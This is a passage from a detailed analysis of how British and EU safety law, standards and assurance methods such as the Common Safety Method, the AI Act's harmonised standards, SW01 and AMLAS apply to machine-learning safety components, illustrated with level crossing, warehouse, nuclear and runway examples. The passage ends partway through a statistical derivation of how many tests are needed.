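A code of practice here means any written set of rules that can control a hazard when someone applies it correctly. It might be a European standard, a national rule or a company document. It must meet three conditions:

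- The railway industry widely recognises it. If not, the proposer has to justify the code, and the assessment body has to find it acceptable.
- It is relevant to the hazard in the system under assessment. Successful use in similar cases is enough to show this.
- Assessment bodies can obtain it on request.

If a code meets these conditions and controls the hazard, the law treats the risk as acceptable and requires no further analysis. A proposer that follows the code only in part must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

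### One level crossing, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a British railway wants to use cameras and an ML component to check that a level crossing is empty. After the barriers close, the signal lets a train through only if the system detects nobody. The hazard is that the system misses a person who has fallen on the track.

The railway could use recognised codes for the barriers, the wiring and the signalling. These codes might also cover some failures of the detector, for example by keeping the signal red if a camera loses power. They would not cover a detector that fails to recognise someone lying down even though its equipment and software have no fault. The supplier might have a good manual on testing for this, but the railway would have to persuade the assessment body to accept it.

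The railway could instead compare the crossing with existing ones that detect obstacles by radar and laser. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. The older crossings may well qualify, but low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Because of differences like this, the railway would have to show that the new crossing is at least as safe as the older ones.

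That is hard to show when both systems rarely fail. In 10,000 staged trials, for example, the old system might miss four people and the new one two others. Even if the two systems were equally reliable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a third of the time.

Explicit risk estimation requires a figure for how often the detector itself misses someone. Suppose that ten times a year someone is still on the crossing after the barriers close, and that the detector misses 1 person in 1,000. It would then miss someone about once in 100 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

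The Common Safety Method sets a benchmark for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident typically affecting very few people but killing at least one. The proposer need not reduce the risk further if such failures happen no more than once in 10 million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). If each miss counts as a failure of this kind, the detector fails about 11 times too often. To meet the benchmark, it could miss no more than about 1 person in 11,400. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 independent, representative trials without a miss.

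Even with that result, the proposer must also use processes defined in commonly acknowledged standards to control systematic faults, which are faults built into a design. An ML component's errors are systematic because training builds them into the model. The railway therefore still needs a recognised standard for machine learning, even if it estimates the risk.

The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail safety regulator, does not plan new rules to fill this gap. It said in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*, published on 29 May 2026, that its role was "not to regulate AI itself". It promised to update its guidance on how the Common Safety Method and Britain's main rail safety regulations apply to digital technology, including AI, and aimed to do so in the third quarter of 2026/27, which ends in December 2026.

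A review of those regulations had found low industry awareness of existing standards and guidance. Better guidance could fix that and explain when a code for machine learning would qualify, but it would not supply the code itself. The regulator also planned to call for more cooperation between manufacturers and duty holders in a digital safety strategy. The railway in this example would need that cooperation to find out how its supplier trained and tested the detector.

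### Harmonised standards and common specifications

EU product law typically sets essential requirements in legislation and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks one or more of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standards, and committees of experts draft them by consensus. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

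Publication of the reference gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. In its request for AI standards, the European Commission applied this to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

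The presumption is weaker than New Zealand's safe harbour because an authority can rebut it. The authority can act against a product that proves dangerous even if the product meets the standard, and may conclude that the standard was deficient.

Firms do not have to use the standards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the AI Act, notes that a provider may interpret the law for itself, but then gets no presumption of conformity. A company that sells a biometric identification system may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise must have an independent body assess it.

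If the standards bodies refuse a request, or if their work is late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications instead. These also give a presumption of conformity, but they are harder to depart from, because the AI Act requires a provider that does not follow them to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Queensland similarly requires a business that departs from an approved code to match it.

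The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies in full from January 2027, provides for both harmonised standards and common specifications. Britain has kept a version of the system in which the government lists "designated standards", and products that meet them are presumed to conform with British law.

### The AI standards in late 2026

By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, gave a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It describes a quality management system for providers of AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and it gained legal effect on 14 October.

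EN 18286 gives firms a clearer way to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in declaring that it "changes everything". The standard is not specific to any sector. It also covers a firm's procedures, not the performance of its products, so a manufacturer could follow it completely and still sell a detector that misses people who kneel.

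The committee responsible has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. The published documents include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which would not help an engineer show that a detector works.

Several standards that deal more directly with the Act's requirements were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of January 2027 for a cybersecurity standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 2027 for a logging standard. The logging draft was due out for comment in February 2025 but went out more than 15 months late.

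Legal effect also requires a further step after publication. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect around the end of August 2027.

The standards bodies missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025.

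One cause was that work began more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the drafters worked from a text that could still change. They also could not simply adopt existing international standards on AI management, because those mainly help an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Experts from many countries take time to agree on such questions.

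National members of the European standards bodies normally comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure, adopted in October 2025, that skips the formal vote if a draft wins enough support at the comment stage. The bodies then publish the draft and leave the comments for the next version. Firms get a standard sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. If the Commission accepts it, firms that follow the flawed version still gain the presumption of conformity.

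The process has drawn criticism from the European Ombudsman, whose *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) was published on 27 November. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission's October proposals aim to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more say.

### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties

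The missing standards led the EU to delay the law itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. Its preamble cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

| High-risk AI system | Original start of duties | New start of duties |
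|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and no later than these new dates. The final law fixes the dates, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

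Firms may comply without a standard, but the EU waited for standards because lawmakers accepted that too many firms would struggle without them. Britain's general safety duties are not tied to codes in this way, and they already apply to AI at work although no approved code for it exists.

Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a firm lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A firm that retrains its system would have to consider whether retraining counts as a significant change. The exemption could discourage a firm from improving an older detector.

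The Omnibus removed machinery, including the port truck and warehouse robot in earlier examples, from the product categories to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These would normally cover a person-detector, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people.

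Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation. So far the only such standard is EN 18286. The Commission must also request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and product safety law together, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

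### Comparison with the British approved code

A firm with an unusual but effective way to test an ML component would face a different task under each system. An airline would have to convince its authority in advance that the method was as safe as EASA's. A railway would have to show its evidence to an independent assessor before making the change. Many manufacturers could assess their own products, but an authority might later disagree. A British employer could start at once, but might have to prove in a criminal court that the method met the law.

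| Device | Who writes it | Who approves it | What following it earns | How a firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British approved code | HSE or another organisation | HSE, with a minister's consent | HSE's assurance, but no statutory immunity | It needs no permission, but if prosecuted must show that it met the law in another way |
| EASA acceptable means of compliance | EASA, often drawing on industry standards | EASA's executive director | A presumption that authorities must accept | It gets its authority's approval first, after showing equivalent safety |
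| Code under the Common Safety Method | Anyone | Nobody in advance, but an assessment body checks its use | The risk counts as acceptable without further analysis | It shows that its alternative is at least as safe, or uses a reference system or risk estimate |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies | The Commission, by publishing a reference | A rebuttable presumption of conformity | It shows directly that it meets the law, sometimes to an independent body |
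| EU common specification under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | A rebuttable presumption of conformity | It justifies its own solution as at least equivalent |

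## What counts as good practice, and how much exists for machine learning

A British firm still needs a benchmark for its precautions when it has no approved code to follow. Safety regulators use relevant good practice, meaning the measures they accept as the standard for controlling a given risk. Approved codes are one of several sources of good practice.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for inspectors, defines good practice as any standard of risk control that HSE has accepted as enough to meet legal requirements, provided that a firm uses it properly and in a relevant case. The case must be relevant because a method can be good practice for one hazard and useless for another. For example, a proven way to guard a conveyor belt does not help an engineer show that a camera will detect people.

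### Good, common and best practice

If most warehouse owners tried out a new robot for an afternoon before putting it to work, that would be common practice, but HSE could still judge it inadequate. Best practice usually means a standard of control above the legal minimum, such as fitting two independent sensors where the law would accept one.

The state of the art is the latest stage of technical development. It matters more in environmental law, where nuclear sites are expected to use the "best available techniques". A testing method from last month's research paper may be state of the art, but a regulator is unlikely to treat it as good practice until it has a record of use.

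Not all regulators use these terms the same way. According to the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, Australia's offshore safety regulator uses "good practice" to mean any well-defined, established industry practice, because it has not endorsed any codes or standards. In Britain, HSE must also recognise a practice for it to count as good practice.

### Where good practice comes from

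HSE treats approved codes and its own guidance as good practice. It may also recognise technical standards, guidance from other government departments, and guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed for its sector. Publication by a standards body therefore does not by itself make a standard good practice. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and established.

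Before recognising a practice, HSE must be satisfied that it takes account of the risks, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible. The practice should remove hazards or control them at source where it can, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It must also define the circumstances in which it applies.

These tests would rule out some plausible advice on machine learning. For example, an industry guide might tell warehouse workers to wear bright jackets so that robots detect them more reliably, but HSE would probably prefer a robot that moves too slowly to injure anyone, or a layout that keeps people and robots apart. A guide that recommended a test method without specifying which sensors, lighting and types of site it covered would fail the test on scope.

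HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* supports codes and standards for components that designers use repeatedly, and written safety demonstrations for whole installations that are complex or where a major accident could happen. An ML component doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a supplier may sell thousands of identical person-detectors, but how often each one fails depends on the site where it is used.

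### Why firms start with good practice

HSE weighs costs and benefits when it recognises a practice as good practice, so it may accept compliance with it as part or all of the proof that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Instructions to inspectors in UKOPA (2025), a document from Britain's pipeline operators, describe good practice as the "minimum compliance standard" and state that some hazards may have no established good practice.

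HSE insists that any alternative be at least as effective, which resembles Queensland's duty to comply with a code or do something equivalent. However, a British court would ask only whether the firm had met the law.

Good practice may not be enough where one event could harm many people and the practice only partly covers the circumstances. In such cases HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. This puts a firm at a disadvantage if its main evidence is a detector's test score.

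Good practice also changes, for reasons that HSE says may include new technology, lower costs, better knowledge of a hazard and a change in how much risk people will accept. New equipment should meet current good practice. When a standard rises, owners of existing equipment must check whether they can meet the new version, and upgrade if that is reasonably practicable. For example, a warehouse that bought its robots under an old test method might have to retest them under a better one.

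### *Baker v Quantum*: how long an official code protects an employer

Problems arise when an official code stays the same while the case for stronger precautions grows. The leading British authority on this is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), in which a knitting factory worker claimed compensation.

In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice on noise. It predated the 1974 Act, so section 17 did not apply to it. The code set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and warned that this limit might not remove all risk of hearing loss.

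Mrs Baker started work at the factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, which caused slight hearing loss, although her employer complied with the code throughout. Each increase of three decibels doubles the sound energy, so noise at the code's limit carried about three times as much energy as the noise she worked in.

Evidence that the limit did not protect everyone became easier to use after 1972. A British Standard published in 1976 allowed employers to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at levels below 90 decibels, though it referred readers to the 1972 code for a limit. In December 1982 Pretty Polly, another hosiery manufacturer in the litigation, circulated an internal table showing the following percentages of workers at risk of hearing damage:

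| Daily noise level | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80 decibels | 0% | 0% |
| 85 decibels | 3% | 10% |
| 90 decibels | 10% | 21% |

The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels in 1982 but withdrew the proposal two years later. In 1986 the European Community adopted a directive that required employers to offer ear protectors above 85 decibels and ensure that workers wore them above 90. Britain consulted on its own rules in 1987 and brought them into force on 1 January 1990.

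The Supreme Court had to decide when employers should have stopped relying on the 1972 limit. By three votes to two, it held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when the proposals in the consultation became generally known. The court also accepted the two years that the trial judge had allowed for introducing ear protection, and Mrs Baker therefore lost.

| Court | Average employers liable from | Better-informed employers liable from |
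|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, for negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Court of Appeal, under the Factories Act 1961 | January 1978 | January 1978 |
| Supreme Court majority, on both grounds | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Supreme Court minority, on both grounds | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The majority, Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville, held that a court must judge whether a workplace was "safe" by the knowledge and standards of the time. They relied on evidence that noise engineers, employers and factory inspectors had generally worked to the 90-decibel limit. The engineers who testified knew of no employer that had used the statistical tables to predict harm to its workforce.

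Lord Kerr, who dissented with Lord Clarke, objected that the code itself contained a warning to employers about workers with sensitive hearing. From 1976 employers could have estimated how many were at risk, and ear protectors were affordable. One expert witness had said that he advised firms on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought that employers should have asked how to avoid that harm.

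Lord Dyson said that following a code may not protect an employer if lobbying weakened the code, apathy prevailed in the industry, or the code has fallen behind technology and science. He also held that an employer can no longer rely on a code once it knows, or ought to know, that the code is out of date.

The earlier date for better-informed employers, January 1985, applied to Pretty Polly and to Meridian, a subsidiary of the textile group Courtaulds. By 1983 both companies understood that noise below 90 decibels was damaging some workers' hearing. Lord Mance would have treated them like other employers, because they had discovered nothing new and had only taken a more cautious view of published facts. He did not have a majority on this point, so the trial judge's date stood. The trial judge had admitted that penalising companies that took noise seriously was unattractive.

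### Applying the case to an outdated machine learning code

Suppose HSE approves a code in 2027 that includes the 3,000 warehouse trials from the earlier example. In 2028, researchers report that common person-detectors often miss people in a new type of reflective jacket. A standards body publishes a cheap test for the problem in 2029. HSE consults in 2031 on adding the test to its code, and the revised code takes effect in 2033.

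Under the majority's reasoning, an average warehouse owner could probably rely on the original code until news of the consultation spread, and would then have a reasonable time to act. A logistics company whose engineers had read the 2028 research and concluded that its robots needed another sensor would be liable sooner. Under Lord Kerr's reasoning, every owner would be liable from soon after 2029, because by then anyone who followed developments could have measured the risk and dealt with it cheaply.

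*Baker* was a civil case under older law, so it does not settle how a criminal court would apply the 1974 Act. The owner would bear the burden of proof under section 40, and Lord Dyson's exceptions would be an obvious basis for the prosecutor to challenge the owner's reliance on the code.

Those exceptions could apply much sooner to machine learning than they did to noise. Lord Clarke observed that the science of noise had scarcely changed between 1970 and the court's decision, but the level of risk people would accept had changed. A supplier may retrain a detector several times a year, and a test designed for one kind of model may fail to detect the faults of another.

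Knowledge is also less evenly spread in machine learning than in noise control. Any employer could buy the British Standard on noise, but a detector's supplier may be the only company with failure reports from hundreds of sites. A court could therefore treat the supplier as better informed than its customers. If suppliers had to share those reports, customers could no longer claim they didn't know about the reported faults.

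### What nuclear regulators found in 2023

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites, has looked for good practice on AI in two regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and firms work through a proposed use together before anyone seeks approval. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the first sandbox, in 2023, which reported that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark for regulating AI.

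The pilot examined an AI system that would help inspectors find defects in nuclear plant, and another that would control or supervise robotic arms handling radioactive material inside a sealed box. Adelard, a safety consultancy, drafted mock safety arguments for the participants to challenge.

The group working on the robotic arms did not think the reliability of an AI component could be quantified. Where a failure could have significant consequences, the report advised designers to set the component's probability of failure to 1, which means assuming that it will fail. The rest of the system then has to keep people safe. In the case of the sealed box, that could mean a container strong enough to withstand the arms' hardest possible blow.

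The pilot also found a possible gap in good practice for maintaining, inspecting and testing AI systems once they are in use. This matters because ageing motors or different lighting can change how a system performs even if nobody alters its software.

### The 2025–26 sandbox

The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with government funding. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two uses of computer vision, in weld inspection and in nuclear waste management. Both relied on supervised models that stop learning before they enter service.

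ONR says the project brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations. Four nuclear companies supplied the examples, and the other regulators included HSE. In workshops of up to a day, participants considered what evidence would show that each system had the right requirements, met them at first and would continue to meet them.

In the first use, an AI component would examine X-ray-type images of welds, flag those with unacceptable defects and clear the rest. A qualified person would review every flagged image but only a sample of the cleared ones. A missed defect could therefore go unnoticed and eventually allow radioactive material to leak.

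The target was to detect 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A detector that only just met this target would still miss one actionable defect in ten. A tester can demonstrate that a detector meets the target with 29 independent, representative defects if it finds them all, or with 46 if it misses one. Even this many defects may be hard to collect, because good manufacturing produces few. The developers may need to use artificial images or images from other applications, and would then have to show that these resemble real defects closely enough.

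The models' training and test sets contained images of defects but none of normal welds. A test on those images could show how many defects a model missed, but not how often it would flag a normal weld as defective.

The waste examples depended even more on other safeguards. In one, an AI component would measure how drops of radioactive sludge deform and advise an operator on how far to fill a container. The provisional target was to assess at least two of every three drops correctly. In the other, a component would pick out particular items of waste, and a separate, non-AI radiation detector would check them. The component detected about 80% of items, whereas the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category.

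ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether any of them could meet the safety requirements would depend on its detailed design and use. The report describes good practice for AI in the nuclear industry as "emerging" and not yet validated by extensive use or regulatory scrutiny. According to the report, each application will probably need its own framework of evidence in the near term. An approved code would spare firms the work of developing these frameworks.

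ONR's research had not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. In some of the sandbox examples, the AI had only a minor safety role because later steps could catch some of its errors. The project therefore provides better evidence about AI inside a well-protected system than about AI that safety mainly depends on.

ONR also concluded that the project had confirmed the advantage of Britain's goal-setting framework over rules-based regimes. This conclusion deserves less weight than the technical findings because ONR was judging its own framework, the project was meant to accelerate the use of AI, and nobody tested the same designs under a rules-based regime. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. The project does show that regulators and firms could discuss these designs in detail without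 finding a legal obstacle.

HSE has surveyed about 250 uses of AI in the industries it regulates. The survey can show where firms use AI and which risks need attention first. On its own, it is evidence only of common practice, so HSE would still have to decide which of the firms' precautions satisfy the law.

### The status of the main technical documents

Several technical documents cover machine learning and safety. Some set requirements that a firm must meet before it can claim to conform, while others only provide information that a firm can use but cannot claim to conform to.

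The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024. It covers AI in functional safety, the field that deals with systems whose correct operation protects people. As a technical report (TR), it contains information but no requirements. The two bodies planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 as its successor. A technical specification (TS) can state requirements, but has less consensus behind it than a full international standard.

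ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent need, and must convert or withdraw it within six years. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, has published a guide, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, which draws heavily on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

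| Document | Scope | Requirements or information |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety in general | Information |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety in general | Requirements in part 1, guidance and examples in parts 2 and 3 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Requirements |
| IET guide | Functional safety in general | Information |

None of these documents is an approved code under the 1974 Act, but HSE could recognise any of them as good practice if it passed the tests described above. Even then, a document's use would depend on how relevant it was to the situation. For example, a port operator could borrow ideas from ISO/PAS 8800 for an automated truck, but would have to justify applying a road-vehicle document to a site with different hazards.

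The nuclear industry has similar material. ONR lists six documents that participants in its sandbox found informative: three research reports, a set of principles agreed with the American and Canadian regulators, an introduction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the IET guide. None of them sets requirements that an inspector could check a system against.

A document that only gives information can still affect a firm's liability. The 1976 British Standard on noise set no limit, yet Lord Kerr used it to fix the date by which employers should have understood the risk. The majority disagreed, largely because employers and their advisers did not use tables like those in the standard at the time. If safety engineers start using the IET guide or TR 5469 routinely, a firm that ignores a danger described in either will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

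## Showing that a safety goal has been met

A firm that has no approved code or established good practice to follow must show for itself that it has met the goal. In high-hazard industries, firms usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe at this airport", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence such as a test result can support each one. An assessor can then challenge the claims, the evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

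### SW01, a goal for air traffic software

SW01 is a British rule on software in air traffic services. Penny and colleagues described a draft of it in 2001, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published the rule in December 2002. The draft's prime objective was to reduce the risks of using the software to a level that was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The draft also required providers to have arguments and evidence available to show this, so a provider could fail to comply even if its software was safe.

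Suppose an airport wants a camera system that warns controllers when a vehicle is on the runway. The draft set four assurance objectives, and the airport would need arguments and evidence for each:

- **Requirements validity.** The software's safety requirements correctly state what is necessary and sufficient for safety. The airport would have to justify how quickly and how reliably the system must give a warning.
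- **Requirements satisfaction.** The software meets those requirements.
- **Requirements traceability.** An assessor can follow each requirement into the design and the finished software, and the software's other functions do not undermine safety.
- **Configuration consistency.** All the evidence comes from a known version of the software, with known settings and data.

The current text is in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). It makes freedom from interference by other software a fifth objective, and its prime objective no longer mentions reasonable practicability. Only the objectives are mandatory. The CAA provides detailed guidance on meeting them, but a provider may use another method if the CAA agrees.

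### Direct evidence, backing evidence and the five levels

SW01 requires two kinds of evidence for each claim. Direct evidence concerns the claim itself, and backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible. If the airport claims that its system detects vehicles at night, the direct evidence might be the results of night trials. The backing evidence would show that the trials resembled normal operation, that the measuring tools worked and that somebody other than the designers ran the trials.

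The evidence must also become more rigorous as the consequences of failure get worse. The CAA expresses this in five assurance evidence levels:

| Level | Worst credible consequence of failure | Main evidence that a function works correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Testing, field experience or analysis |
| 2 | Significant incident | Testing, field experience or analysis |
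| 3 | Major incident | Analysis, supported by testing |
| 4 | Serious incident | Analysis, supported by testing |
| 5 | Accident | Analysis, supported by testing |

A separate department must assess the evidence at level 4, and a separate organisation must assess it at level 5. Penny and colleagues explain that the higher levels require more than one source of evidence because testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and because a second, independent argument may expose something the first one missed.

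Other safeguards can lower the level. If an undetected vehicle could cause a collision, the camera system starts at level 5. An independent radar that gives the same warning would lower it to level 3. At least two strong safeguards outside the camera system could lower it to level 2, where testing can be the main evidence. The provider works out the level, and the CAA reviews it when deciding whether to approve the system.

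### Why the CAA added a points system

Penny and colleagues expected providers to find SW01 difficult because it required them to show how a particular product behaved, whereas many were used to documenting the effort they had put into building good software. Contractors working under similar defence standards had struggled to write reasonable arguments or find convincing evidence. Some had brought in safety specialists only after the design was finished, when it was too late to choose a design whose safety would be easier to demonstrate. Others had used bought-in components with little supporting evidence, or had not recorded basic data such as operating hours.

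The drafters thought the level of evidence should also depend on how novel and complex a project was and how many subcontractors it had, but could not find an acceptable way to put this into a rule.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) acknowledges that everyone agreed with SW01's principles but that providers were "unclear how to address the objectives". COTS means "commercial off the shelf" and covers standard products such as modems and network switches. The guidance, first issued in 2008, is an acceptable means of compliance. It supplies ready-made arguments for the provider to complete, and tables that award points for different types of evidence. To show that equipment meets its safety requirements, a provider needs 100 points for evidence that failures are rare enough and another 100 for evidence that the equipment's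 functions work.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) described the weightings as subjective and planned to make them more objective in stages, starting in 2010, but its web page for *AMC to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010) still lists the March 2010 version as current. SW01 began as a goal and acquired something close to an approved code within six years, because firms wanted to know what would be enough to comply. The points system made compliance more predictable, but only for simple equipment with modest reliability targets.

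### AMLAS, a method for machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent set of ready-made arguments with official status, but researchers at the University of York have developed an unofficial one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, AMLAS, which has six stages. Each stage has a template that developers fill in to produce part of the safety case. The paper's main example is an ML component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

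1. **Scope.** The team defines the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must falsely report a sign in less than 1% of frames, and locate real ones to within 1.2 metres.
2. **ML requirements.** The team turns these into measures that suit a model. Here the detector must score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines how many signs it finds, how often it is wrong and how accurately it draws a box around each sign. It must keep this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.
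3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and checks them. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove any signs that do not exist on British roads.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and test the candidates. They then pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.
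5. **Verification.** Separate people test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used, including difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. For some properties they may also be able to use mathematical proof, although current methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model on the hardware that will run it and arranges to monitor it in use. The in-car computer may need a compressed model that stores its numerical values less precisely, which can make it less accurate.

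A problem found in a later stage can require the team to return to an earlier one. If verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, for example, the team may need to revise the requirements and collect more images.

AMLAS gives a team a structure for its argument, but the team still has to decide how good the detector must be. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise measures for ML safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective, and how to check that the evidence remains valid throughout the system's life. AMLAS mainly covers supervised models that stop learning before they enter service.

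Researchers have applied the method to a wildfire alert system, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and medical software. An unforeseen hazard appeared during clinical use of one system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The software could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so its developers had to revisit their original analysis. These cases show that teams can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents.

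*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone et al., 2022) compared AMLAS with the existing practices of two companies that develop medical ML systems. One system helps radiologists decide whether to recall patients after a mammogram, and the other predicts who is likely to need unplanned care. Both companies measured their models' performance carefully and treated better figures as evidence of greater safety, but neither explicitly derived its ML safety requirements from the safety requirements of the wider system. Two companies are a small sample, and one of the reviewers also helped to develop AMLAS, but deriving those requirements is the step that matters most for requirements validity.

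### Where SW01's objectives strain

The runway camera system would probably use an ML component to recognise vehicles. SW01 applies to software in general, so the airport would have to meet the same objectives as for conventional code.

Requirements validity is the hardest to show. The airport can validly require the system to warn controllers of any vehicle on the runway, but developers must turn this into something they can measure, and the measure may not match the requirement. In the stop-sign example, a detector that found 90% of the signs, drew every box accurately and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90 for average precision. It would meet the ML requirement but not the original safety requirement to find the sign in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to justify the threshold.

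Under SW01's guidance, providers should also identify all the hazardous ways the software could fail. At levels 4 and 5, they must examine the source code to do this. Reading the code that runs an ML model will not reveal that the detector confuses a grey van with wet concrete, because that fault lies in the model's learned values.

Traceability is nearly as difficult, because an assessor can't routinely identify a group of learned values that corresponds to a requirement such as "detect vans at night". AMLAS instead links each hazard to a safety requirement, then to an ML requirement, a data requirement and a set of images. An assessor can confirm that the team collected night-time images of vans, but not that the model learned the right features from them.

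In the 2001 draft, the objective required the provider to trace requirements into the implementation. In the 2019 text, the provider must trace each requirement to the level of design at which it demonstrates that the software meets that requirement. A provider that tests the model as a whole could therefore argue that it need only trace the requirement to the whole model. This would arguably comply, but an assessor would learn very little from it.

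A similar problem affects freedom from interference. If one model detects both vehicles and aircraft, the two functions share learned values, so retraining the model to improve one could damage the other. The CAA's guidance does not allow arguments that functions within a single software unit are independent. Every safety requirement in that unit takes the level of the most critical one, so the whole model would need the evidence required for its most critical function.

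Requirements satisfaction is hard to demonstrate at level 3 and above, because the guidance calls for analysis showing that the source code implements each function correctly. Developers cannot do this for a learned function. The airport could propose a different method to the CAA, or add enough safeguards to reduce the component to level 2. The second option resembles the advice from ONR's 2023 sandbox to design the rest of the system as if the AI component will fail.

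Configuration consistency is the easiest objective to meet if the model no longer changes. The airport can record the exact model, its training and test data, and the software that runs it. But if the supplier compresses the model to run on the airport's computers, the earlier test results no longer come from the version in use. A model that keeps learning in service could not meet the objective as currently written, because no test result would apply to the current version for long.

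### How many tests a claim needs

If analysis cannot show that a learned function is correct, the claim depends heavily on statistics. SW01's guidance requires at least 95% confidence when statistical testing or field experience is the main evidence.

Suppose the airport wants to show that its system misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 10,000. Each vehicle that enters the runway is a demand, meaning an occasion on which the system has to act. If the true probability of failure per demand is p, the chance of passing N independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The airport needs enough tests for a system this bad to have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

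(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05

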